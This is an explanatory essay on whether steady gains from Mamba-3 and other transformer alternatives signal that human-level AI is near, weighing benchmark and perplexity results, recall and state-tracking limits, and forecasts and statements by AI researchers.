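# Does steady progress on Mamba and other alternative architectures mean that human-level AI is near?

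## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all large ones use the transformer, a neural network architecture from 2017. A network's architecture specifies which operations it applies to its input, and in what order. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many full or partial replacements for the transformer, and the best known, Mamba, is now in its third version. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that among models with 1.5 billion parameters, the best Mamba-3 variant scores 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer on a set of standard tests, and 1.9 points higher than Mamba-2.

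Numbers like these invite an inference. A new architecture beats the transformer by a few points, the next version adds a few more, so human-level AI must be near. Human-level AI here means AI that does nearly all mainly non-physical work at least as well as skilled people, and "near" means within about five years. The inference holds only if four separate claims are all true:

- The gain that researchers measure in a small model is still there in a large one.
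- Gains of this sort add up to much of the progress of AI.
- The tests measure what human-level work requires.
- The steps that remain come soon enough to fit into about five years.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. An architecture could keep its lead at every size and still matter little if most progress comes from larger training runs. It could raise scores for years on tests that leave out something an accountant or an engineer does every day. And a design that succeeds on every count, but only in 2045, is no reason to expect human-level AI by 2031. If any of the claims is false, Mamba's scores are poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, though it could still arrive soon by some other route.

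### Tokens, parameters, training and benchmarks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it processes those lists. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news outlet Transformer, calls them "numerical knobs", and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them.

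Training sets the model's parameters. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that anyone can use to score any model. A lead of 2.2 points in accuracy means about two more right answers per hundred questions.

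### How a transformer differs from a recurrent network

Before 2017, the standard design for text was the recurrent network, in particular a version called the LSTM. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each step, it computes the new memory from the old memory and the current token.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, named two drawbacks of this step-by-step processing. The network cannot begin step 500 until it has finished step 499, so the work on a single text cannot spread across the many parallel units of a modern chip. Information from the third token also reaches the five-hundredth only through 497 successive updates of the memory, and such long paths make connections between distant tokens hard to learn.

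The transformer replaces the running memory with attention. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, gives each earlier token a weight according to how well it matches, and adds up their contents in proportion to the weights. Any two tokens are then one step apart. During training the whole text is already available, so all the comparisons can run at once.

The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows faster than the length of the text. Comparing each token in a text of n tokens with every earlier one takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 tokens and 1,999,000 for 2,000. Doubling the text therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons, and a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. A recurrent network takes one step per token, so doubling the text only doubles the number of steps.

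Whether this matters depends on the length of the text. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) estimates that an attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations and a recurrent layer n·d², where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. Ignoring constants, the ratio is n/d, and d was 512 in the paper's base model. The model was meant for translating sentences, and for a sentence of 50 tokens, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence. For a document of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 200 times as many. Much of the interest in alternatives arose because people began to feed models whole books and code repositories, for which attention requires far more computation than it did for the sentences of 2017.

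Lahoti and colleagues note that a transformer also needs more memory with each token it writes, because it stores an entry for every token so far, while a recurrent network's memory needs stay constant. A state space model is a kind of recurrent network that updates its memory by a linear rule, which lets it train in parallel. Mamba is a state space model. Like older recurrent networks, it needs relatively little computation and memory to generate text, but it trains faster than they do. It still has to compress the past into a memory of fixed size, and it cannot look up what it fails to keep. Hybrid models compromise by mixing attention layers with fixed-memory layers.

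### How researchers measure a gain

Benchmark points are one measure of progress, but much of the research on architectures uses another, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the right token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The model's loss is the average over a long text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better for both. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

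Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

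Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that fall. A common form is

L(C) = E + k·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. It depends on the text and should be the same for every architecture. The coefficient k sets how high the curve lies above E, and the exponent a sets how fast the curve falls as C increases.

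In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to small transformers and small LSTMs that they trained on the same web text. With E at 1.9, the fit gave k = 86.2 and a = 0.093 for the transformer, and k = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM. The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. Ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the transformer's reducible loss (the part above E) and about 14 per cent of the LSTM's. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute for the transformer and roughly 31,000 times for the LSTM. These fits are based on models of at most 29 million parameters, so they are better evidence about the shape of the curves than about any model in use today.

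Two such curves can be compared to find a new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's result. If a new architecture reaches a given loss with half the compute of the old one, its gain is 2. The gain can be scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. On their curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach 4.4.

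Other improvements lower k without changing a, so the gain is the same factor at every scale. If a new design cut k by 5 per cent in the transformer fit, its compute-equivalent gain would be 0.95 to the power of −1/0.093, or about 1.7. An improvement that is hardly visible in the loss can therefore save 40 per cent of the training bill, but a developer could get the same result with the old architecture by buying 1.7 times the compute.

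A lead in benchmark points at one model size could come from a lower k, in which case it stays a modest constant saving, or from a larger a, in which case it grows. It could also come from a design with a lower k and a smaller a, which does better in small models and worse in big ones. Benchmark points also don't translate directly into compute. To convert them, someone has to find out how much more compute the transformer would need to gain the same 2.2 points.

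### A new architecture and a new paradigm

People who say that AI needs "something new" often mean different things. A paradigm is the whole way of building an AI system, including the architecture, the training goal, the data and the manner of learning. Mamba replaces attention with another operation and keeps the rest of the paradigm. A Mamba language model still learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and its parameters still stop changing when training ends.

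By this standard, even the move from LSTMs to transformers was only a change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues could compare the two on one curve because both can learn the same task from the same text. So a change of architecture can have very large effects without being a change of paradigm.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants more than that. His proposal, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), would change the architecture and also most of the rest. As the publication Transformer describes it, the system would learn from sights and sounds as well as words, and would predict an abstract summary of what comes next, whereas a language model predicts the words themselves. A companion system would act and learn from the results. Other critics accept the structure of language models and blame the way developers train them.

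Much of the dispute over Mamba depends on this distinction. If the present paradigm is enough, a better architecture gets developers to human-level AI sooner or at lower cost. But if the paradigm lacks something necessary, architectures within it could keep improving for a long time, with scores rising at every step, and never supply the missing part. Lower loss per unit of compute cannot settle which of these is true, because it measures how efficiently a model learns to predict text, not whether learning to predict text is enough.

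### What counts as human-level

The definition of human-level AI also varies. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about it in two ways. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest round, gives both results. Researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they answered 2098.

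That is a gap of 56 years within one survey. It is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could, on the face of it, do every job. The survey does not establish why the gap is so large, but suggests that definitions and wording account for part of it. The 2023 round also had a gap, of more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Quoting only one of the two dates therefore largely determines the conclusion.

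The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of human-level AI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert's date for general agreement that such a system exists is 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out jobs and instead requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", as measured by the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. A system might pass those tests and still perform poorly in a job. The sense of "human-level" that matters for the inference about Mamba is closest to the Institute's but less demanding, because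 it requires the system to match skilled people rather than the top tenth of each profession and sets no limit on cost.

### Three views of the gains

Optimists about new designs hold that the transformer was a sudden large step, that Mamba and its relatives show progress towards the next one, and that such a step could soon bring human-level AI. Those who put scale first answer that most progress has come from larger training runs, so a better architecture mainly allows the same progress with somewhat less computing. Their view doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. The sceptics think that both Mamba and the transformer lack something that human-level intelligence needs, such as learning from experience after training, and that a higher score for either doesn't bring human-level AI closer.

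## What Mamba does and how much each version has gained

Mamba replaces attention with a memory of fixed size that the model rewrites at every token. Two equations, here in the notation of Lahoti and colleagues, describe the rewriting:

h_t = α_t·h_(t−1) + γ_t·B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

In these equations, x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the memory after that step, and y_t is the output. The factor α_t, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the model keeps, and γ_t sets how strongly the new input enters. B_t determines where in the memory the input goes, and C_t determines which parts of the memory contribute to the output. The model computes all four from each token, using formulas it learned in training.

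The step size Δ_t controls both how much of its memory Mamba keeps and how much weight it gives the current token. In Mamba-2, α_t equals exp(Δ_t·A), where A is a negative number, and γ_t equals Δ_t. A large Δ_t erases most of the memory and gives the current token a heavy weight, while a Δ_t near zero leaves the memory almost unchanged.

### Three steps with a one-number memory

Suppose the memory is a single number and B and C are both 1. Gu and Dao (2023) proved in *Mamba*, the paper that introduced the architecture, that γ_t = 1 − α_t in a simple case of this kind. The new memory is then a weighted average of the old memory and the new input.

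Say a text contains a price of 10, then a filler word that the network happens to represent as 4, then a corrected price of 2. The network has learned to set α to 0.1 at a price, 0.99 at a filler word and 0.05 at a correction. The memory starts at zero.

- Price: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Filler: 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 4 = 8.95
- Correction: 0.05 × 8.95 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.35

The filler word barely changes the memory, and the correction replaces nearly all of it. If α were fixed at 0.5 for every token, the memory would go from 5 to 4.5 to 3.25, and the filler word would contribute as much to the final value as the correction.

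A real layer does this with many numbers at once. Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with a width of 2,048, which the Mamba layer doubles to 4,096. Each of those 4,096 channels has a state of 128 numbers, so each layer's memory holds about half a million numbers.

The update is linear, which is why Mamba can train in parallel when an LSTM can't. Written out, the memory after three steps is

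h_3 = α_3·α_2·γ_1·x_1 + α_3·γ_2·x_2 + γ_3·x_3

Every weight in this sum depends only on the tokens, which are all known in advance during training, so a chip can compute the products in groups and combine them afterwards. An LSTM passes its memory through a nonlinear function at every step, so its update can't be expanded into a sum like this.

### What selectivity added in 2023

State space models existed before Mamba. In S4, the best known of them, α, B and C were the same for every token. That made S4 fast to train, because a fixed rule can be applied to a whole sequence as one convolution, an operation that slides the same weights along the input. These models did well on audio but poorly on text. Gu and Dao attributed the poor results on text to the fixed rule, because a model that treats every token alike cannot skip irrelevant ones. In Mamba, they computed B, C and the step size from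 the current token, a change they call selectivity.

The Mamba paper tests selectivity on a toy task called selective copying. The model receives a few tokens to memorise, scattered at random among tokens to ignore, and has to reproduce the memorised ones in order. S4 got 18.3 per cent right. Adding selectivity to the same layer raised that to 97.0 per cent, and the full Mamba design reached 99.8.

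A second task tests whether a model that has seen "Harry Potter" once will predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba still solved the task perfectly at about a million tokens. No other design they tried stayed accurate beyond twice its training length, although they couldn't test the attention models past 16,384 tokens because they ran out of memory.

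A selective model can't use the convolution shortcut, because its rule changes from token to token. Gu and Dao instead used a routine that computes the recurrence in parallel groups and keeps the full memory in the chip's small, fast storage. They report that the resulting model generates text five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

The largest language model in the 2023 paper, called "Mamba-3B" in the abstract because of its size, has 2.8 billion parameters. It is the first version of Mamba, and people sometimes confuse it with Mamba-3, the third version, which came out in March 2026. Mamba-3B averaged 63.3 per cent on six standard tests. Pythia, a family of openly available transformers trained on the same 300 billion tokens, averaged 59.1 per cent at the same size and 61.7 per cent at 6.9 billion parameters. The often repeated claim that Mamba matches transformers twice its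 size comes from this comparison.

That claim depends heavily on the choice of Pythia. About half a year later, in *Transformers are SSMs*, the same two researchers (Dao and Gu, 2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with a more modern recipe on 300 billion tokens of the same text collection. On a slightly larger set of tests it averaged 60.2 per cent, against 59.9 for the 2023 Mamba and 55.7 for Pythia. The better recipe alone raised the transformer's score by 4.5 points, which erased Mamba's lead. In 2023 Gu and Dao had claimed only that Mamba matched the stronger recipe, based on scaling curves for models up to about 1.3 billion parameters. Matching a well-trained transformer without any attention was still new, and it made people take the design seriously.

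### What Mamba-2 gave up for speed

In the first Mamba, different numbers in the memory could fade at different rates. In Mamba-2, whole blocks of the memory share a single α. Dao and Gu say this slightly reduces expressive power but makes training much faster. They report that the core layer runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's, and that the memory can be eight times as large with little slowdown.

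The speed comes from a close relation between the recurrence and attention. If one writes out the output at step t in the way shown above for h_3, an earlier token j enters with the weight

(α_t·α_(t−1)···α_(j+1)) · γ_j · (C_t·B_j)

The last factor measures how well the information sought at the current token, C_t, matches the information available from token j, B_j. Attention makes the same comparison, but Mamba-2 doesn't rescale the weights to add up to one, and it multiplies each match by the fading since token j. Because the two computations are so similar, Mamba-2 can run as a series of matrix multiplications, for which AI chips have special units. Its core layer becomes faster than a well-optimised attention layer at about 2,000 tokens and is six times as fast at 16,000. On short texts, the model as a whole may still train more slowly than a transformer, because half of a transformer's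 layers are simple ones that chips run very efficiently.

The new version gained almost nothing in quality. At 2.7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 averaged 60.2 per cent, 0.3 points above Mamba and level with the modern transformer. At 1.3 billion, both versions of Mamba averaged 56.4 per cent. Lahoti and colleagues, including Dao and Gu themselves, now write that Mamba-2 did worse than Mamba when both used the same resources to generate text.

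### What Mamba-3 changed

Mamba-3 changes Mamba-2's discretization, the kind of number stored in its memory, and the number of inputs that enter the memory at each step.

Discretization is the rule that turns a smooth process into steps. The theory behind state space models describes a memory that changes continuously while input flows in, but a language model receives its input one token at a time. Something has to estimate how much input arrived between two steps. Mamba and Mamba-2 use the value at the end of the interval. Mamba-3 uses a weighted mix of both ends, which adds a term for the previous token:

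h_t = α_t·h_(t−1) + β_t·B_(t−1)·x_(t−1) + γ_t·B_t·x_t

with β_t = (1 − λ_t)·Δ_t·α_t and γ_t = λ_t·Δ_t. The model computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If λ_t is always 1, the extra term vanishes and the old rule returns. In a 440-million-parameter model, Lahoti and colleagues found that going back to the old rule raised perplexity from 15.72 to 15.81. Much more depended on a humbler addition, a set of learned constants that Mamba-3 adds to B and C. Without those constants perplexity was 16.49.

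Mamba-3's memory holds complex numbers, each a pair of ordinary numbers that represents a point in a plane. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate the point around the origin as well as pull it inwards. In Mamba-2, α_t is always positive, so a stored value can fade but never change sign. Mamba-3 can change the sign by rotating the value halfway around the origin. The rotations take little extra computation because the model can apply them to B and C instead of in the memory update. Transformers already use a similar method to mark the positions of tokens.

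The multi-input variant makes better use of the hardware. When a model generates text one token at a time, the chip spends most of its time moving the memory in and out of storage. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that Mamba does about 2.5 arithmetic operations for every byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 chip could do about 295 on a well-suited task. Extra arithmetic therefore adds almost no time. The multi-input variant writes four inputs into the same memory at each step, while the basic variant writes one. A single generation step of its core layer takes 0.179 milliseconds, compared with 0.203 for Mamba-2 in the same setting. During training, however, the multi-input layer runs about half as fast as the basic one.

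Many architectures resemble Mamba, and some perform nearly as well. Gated DeltaNet also carries a fixed-size memory forward, but where Mamba adds new content to the existing memory, Gated DeltaNet looks up what the memory currently returns for a given cue and stores only the correction. RWKV is a recurrent network that grew out of a simplified form of attention. In the 2023 tests, an early version with 3 billion parameters averaged 59.6 per cent, close to Pythia and well behind Mamba, though it had trained on shorter stretches of text. xLSTM, from a group that includes one of the LSTM's inventors, adds a larger memory and new gates to the LSTM. Lahoti and colleagues note that the theories behind such models have largely converged, so an improvement to one model often carries over to the others.

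### What the gains are worth

For their main test, Lahoti and colleagues trained models of 180 million, 440 million, 880 million and 1.5 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of educational web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens. They made the multi-input models slightly narrower elsewhere to keep parameter counts equal. This comparison is fairer than the one with Pythia because a single team trained the transformers and their rivals with the same procedure.

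These are the results at 1.5 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how large a transformer would have to be to reach the same perplexity, relative to the transformer tested.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Transformer size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 10.51 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 10.47 | 1.02 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8 | 10.45 | 1.04 |
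| Mamba-3, basic | 56.4 | 10.35 | 1.10 |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 57.6 | 10.24 | 1.18 |

The calculation uses the rate at which the transformer improves with size. Its perplexity fell from 11.42 at 880 million parameters to 10.51 at 1.5 billion, a 1.70-fold increase in size. In logarithms, that is an improvement of ln(11.42/10.51) = 0.083 for growth of ln(1.70) = 0.533, so the slope is 0.156. Reaching 10.24, the perplexity of the best Mamba-3, takes a further improvement of ln(10.51/10.24) = 0.026. At that slope, this requires growth of 0.026/0.156 = 0.167, and e^0.167 is about 1.18. A transformer with roughly 1.2 times the parameters, or about 1.8 billion, should match the best Mamba-3.

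Training a model with 1.2 times the parameters on the same text takes 1.2 times the compute, so at this size the best Mamba-3 has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 over the transformer.

The calculation takes its slope from two points and extends it a little past the larger one. Real curves flatten as loss approaches its floor, which would raise the answer slightly, to 1.21 with the floor of 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their own web text. The calculation also fixes the amount of text at 100 billion tokens, so a developer who could add text as well as parameters might need less extra compute. Each perplexity comes from one reported training run, and a lucky or unlucky run could shift a gap of 0.27 somewhat. None of these corrections looks large enough to raise the answer from 1.2 to 3.

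Benchmark accuracy gives a larger figure. The transformer gained 2.6 points between 880 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and on that slope another 2.2 points would take about 1.6 times the parameters. Perplexity is probably the better guide, because it averages over far more predictions than there are questions in a handful of tests. The multi-input model's lead over the transformer is also steadier in perplexity. Its accuracy was 0.7 points higher at the smallest size, then 1.4, 2.5 and 2.2 points higher as the models grew, while its perplexity was between 2.4 and 2.7 per cent lower at every size. These runs can't show whether the lead persists in models above about 3 billion parameters.

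Even the larger figure is modest. It is less than the gain from increasing a model from 880 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which nobody would take as a sign that human-level AI was close. Progress between versions was also uneven. Mamba-2 was roughly level with the transformer and Mamba-3 is slightly ahead, so new versions have appeared more steadily than their quality has improved.

Lahoti and colleagues say they designed Mamba-3 from an "inference-first" perspective, which means they focused on how efficiently the trained model runs. Beating the transformer on accuracy was not the main purpose. They argue that AI systems now spend much of their compute on long chains of reasoning and on agents working in parallel, so efficient text generation matters more than it used to. For prompts and answers of 512 tokens, the basic Mamba-3 took about as long as a transformer of roughly similar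 size running on widely used serving software. At 16,384 tokens, it took about a seventh of the time. The multi-input variant also matched Mamba-2's perplexity with a memory half as large.

Cheaper generation could make AI systems more capable by letting developers spend the savings on longer reasoning. But here too, a larger budget can buy the same kind of gain, and the gain grows with the length of the text.

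### Exact recall

A model with a fixed memory has to select what to store before it is clear what will be needed. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple task that exposes this limit, repeating a string of tokens exactly.

Their proof is a counting argument. If the memory can be in S states, the model can produce at most S different copies. There are D^L strings of length L over an alphabet of D tokens, so if all strings are equally likely, the share that the model copies correctly is at most S/D^L. Once the string contains more information than the memory can hold, copying must fail, however many parameters the model has. This limit doesn't apply to a transformer, because its memory grows with the text. It copies by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then writing the token that comes next. Jelassi and colleagues showed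 that two layers are enough to do this. The method fails only when the same run of tokens occurs twice in the original.

The bound is high for models of realistic size. By their estimate, a memory of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the half-million numbers in one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 could hold more than 500,000 tokens if each number were stored at 16 bits. So if such a model fails to recall something from a page of text, it has enough space but has not learned to use it for exact storage.

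Experiments support this. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples. They then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters, until all of them copied perfectly, and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' declined slowly. This is consistent with Mamba's perfect score on the "Harry Potter" task at a million tokens, since that task requires the model to remember one item and ignore the rest, while copying requires it to remember every token.

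They also gave a phone book to models that others had trained on ordinary text, and asked for one person's number. Pythia clearly beat Mamba at every size they compared, even though Mamba has lower perplexity on the text collection both were trained on. So a model can predict text better on average and still be worse at looking things up, and a perplexity comparison, such as the 1.2 above, doesn't show this difference.

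Dao and Gu found that a larger memory helps on a synthetic test of recalling many pairs of items. Accuracy rose steadily as they increased the state size from 16 to 64 to 256, and Mamba-2 did better even than attention. On real documents, the transformer still does better. Lahoti and colleagues ran their 1.5-billion-parameter models on SWDE and FDA, which require a model to extract stated facts from loosely structured documents. The transformer scored 48.9 on SWDE and 58.4 on FDA. Mamba-2 scored 30.7 and 23.7, and the basic Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4 despite its better perplexity. The best scores from any model without attention were 36.3 on SWDE and 29.3 on FDA.

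Mamba-3 did better on other kinds of recall. On trivia questions with a supporting text, it trailed the transformer by only three points. On the easiest of three tests that hide one fact in a long filler text, it found the fact 88.2 per cent of the time in texts twice as long as those it had trained on, compared with 62.0 per cent for Mamba-2. The transformer found it in none of them, probably because of its method of encoding positions, which has known alternatives. But extracting facts from documents is a large part of office work, and a loss of 20 to 35 points there matters more than a gain of two points on short multiple-choice questions. Lahoti and colleagues themselves expect developers to use layers like theirs mainly in hybrid models, where a few attention layers retrieve the facts.

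### State tracking

State tracking means following a series of changes and knowing the result. For example, five people each hold a coin, and all but one of the coins are dimes. They trade in pairs many times, and the model has to say who ends up with the coin that isn't a dime. Following the variables in a program or the characters in a long story requires the same skill.

Mamba has the same theoretical limit on this as a transformer, even though it carries a memory forward and updates it step by step. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it must reach its answer in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input is. Computer scientists call the class of problems solvable in this way TC⁰. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba fall within TC⁰ too. Mamba's steps can run in parallel, which makes it fast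 to train but also limits it in this way.

Tracking the order of five objects under arbitrary swaps almost certainly lies outside that class, though this depends on a conjecture that most specialists accept and nobody has proved. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that one can convert any other state-tracking problem in the same family into one of rearranging five objects. Merrill and colleagues showed how to convert the swap problem into chess, written in a notation that lists only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. A model that can't follow the swaps therefore can't, in the worst case, follow a chess game in that notation.

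The difficulty lies in the update rule. In Mamba, α only scales the numbers in the memory, and scaling by 0.5 and then by 0.9 gives the same result as scaling in the opposite order. But the order of swaps matters. Swapping the first and third cups, and then the third and fifth, leaves the cups in a different arrangement from making the same two swaps in the opposite order.

Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, S4 and Mamba on three problems that each involve 60 possible states and differ only in how the states combine. None of these models learned the hardest problem with a fixed number of layers, while an older, simple recurrent network needed only one layer. The transformers, S4 and Mamba also struggled with easier problems that they might, in theory, be able to solve.

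Parity is among the easiest cases of state tracking. It is like tracking a light switch that starts off. Each 1 in the input flips the switch, each 0 leaves it alone, and the model has to determine whether the light is on at the end. Parity is in TC⁰, but Mamba-2 fails at it because its memory can only fade, not flip. Mamba-3's complex-valued memory solves it directly. Each 1 turns the stored point by half a circle, so an even number of 1s returns the point to where it started.

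Lahoti and colleagues trained small models on sequences of up to 160 symbols and tested them on 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. On arithmetic with remainders, Mamba-3 scored 98.5 without brackets and 87.8 with them, while Mamba-2 scored 47.8 and 0.9. Without its data-dependent rotations, Mamba-3 fell to about the level of guessing on all three tasks, so the rotations were the cause of its higher scores. A variant of Gated DeltaNet that allows negative factors matched Mamba-3 on parity and did slightly better on arithmetic, scoring 99.3 without brackets and 93.5 with them.

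This is a new ability, unlike a 2 per cent reduction in perplexity, but Lahoti and colleagues claim it mainly for the easier class of problems that includes parity. Rotating a point by two angles gives the same result in either order, so Mamba-3 presumably still can't solve the five-cups problem.

A linear model can, in principle, handle the harder class. Merrill and colleagues modified a state space model so that each token could mix the numbers in the memory, whereas Mamba only scales them. One layer of the modified model learned to track the five objects while still training in parallel. They left open whether such a design is practical for large language models. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points to a further difficulty with uncertain swaps. If every swap is known for certain, a memory of n − 1 numbers is enough to track n objects, so five objects need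 4. When some swaps are uncertain, a full account needs a probability for every possible order, which for five objects means 120 numbers.

It is harder to judge how much the limit matters in practice. The transformer has it too, and transformers write working code. The theorems also concern a model that must answer immediately. A model that first writes down the arrangement after each swap can work one step at a time, because it runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. Because both share the limit, Mamba's first two versions had no advantage over the transformer at state tracking, which its recurrent design had seemed likely to help with. The third version has a partial advantage.

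## The view that a new architecture could soon bring human-level AI

Mamba-3 improves on the transformer by about as much as a 20 per cent larger training run would. People who think a new architecture could soon bring human-level AI mostly argue from the transformer's own history rather than from gains of that size. The transformer was introduced in 2017 for translating sentences, and it became the basis of nearly every large language model that followed.

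### The precedent of 2017

Few people saw the importance of the transformer when the paper came out. According to Znews' *Khoảnh khắc Open AI vượt mặt Google*, a Vietnamese account of OpenAI's early years, even Google, whose researchers had invented it, had no immediate success with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that he thought nobody at Google had grasped how far the transformer's effects would reach. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, recalled that his group knew at once it was what they needed. At his suggestion, a colleague began testing the design and made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years. OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT, in June 2018, a year after the paper.

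So a design that brings a large jump can look like just another sequence model, and a small team can build on it quickly. Early readers might also underrate it because researchers first test new ideas in small models, where an advantage that grows with compute, like the transformer's over the LSTM, is smallest.

But this is a single case, chosen because it succeeded. Many other designs since 2017 have also looked like one more sequence model, and so far none has turned out to be more than that. The precedent shows that a jump of this size can happen, but it can't tell us how often to expect one.

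### Altman's bet

Altman has made the prediction most directly. He told students at TreeHacks, a Stanford hackathon, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. The video of the talk appeared on 8 March 2026, and Lu (2026) summarises it in *Weekly Video Digest*. Altman probably made the remark on 14 February. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) covers his appearance there that evening and reports another prediction that is also in the video. He said that students then in their second year, who would normally graduate in 2028, would graduate into a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

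In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, reads the remark about architecture as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman did not say that AGI depends on the new architecture, and he predicted AGI by 2028 in the same talk. A company can know how to build AGI and still expect a better method to be found. According to Marcus's transcription, Altman also suggested using existing AI models to look for the breakthrough.

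Altman's other statements fit this reading better than they fit Marcus's. In a later Stanford talk, covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", though he granted that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the question of how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, Altman forecast late in 2026 that progress would speed up again in 2027, and pointed to OpenAI's next class of models.

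Altman expects human-level AI soon and also expects a large gain from a new architecture, but he does not base the first prediction on the second. He described the expected gain as a bet and did not say what the architecture would look like.

### The researchers who left large laboratories

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of research lasted until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Now, he said in a remark quoted by Transformer, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He argues this partly because developers are running out of text. Philipp Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as saying in 2024 that "we have but one internet". If more computing no longer comes with more data, new ideas have to supply more of the progress. Those ideas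 could concern training as well as architecture, so Sutskever's position is broader than a bet on replacing the transformer.

Jerry Tworek spent almost seven years at OpenAI and led its work on o1 and o3, models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start*, 2026), he had trouble getting resources for his next projects and disagreed with the chief scientist about the direction of research. He left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had co-led pre-training for Google's Gemini models. The Decoder (*Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*) reports that the company aims to develop new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than transformers.

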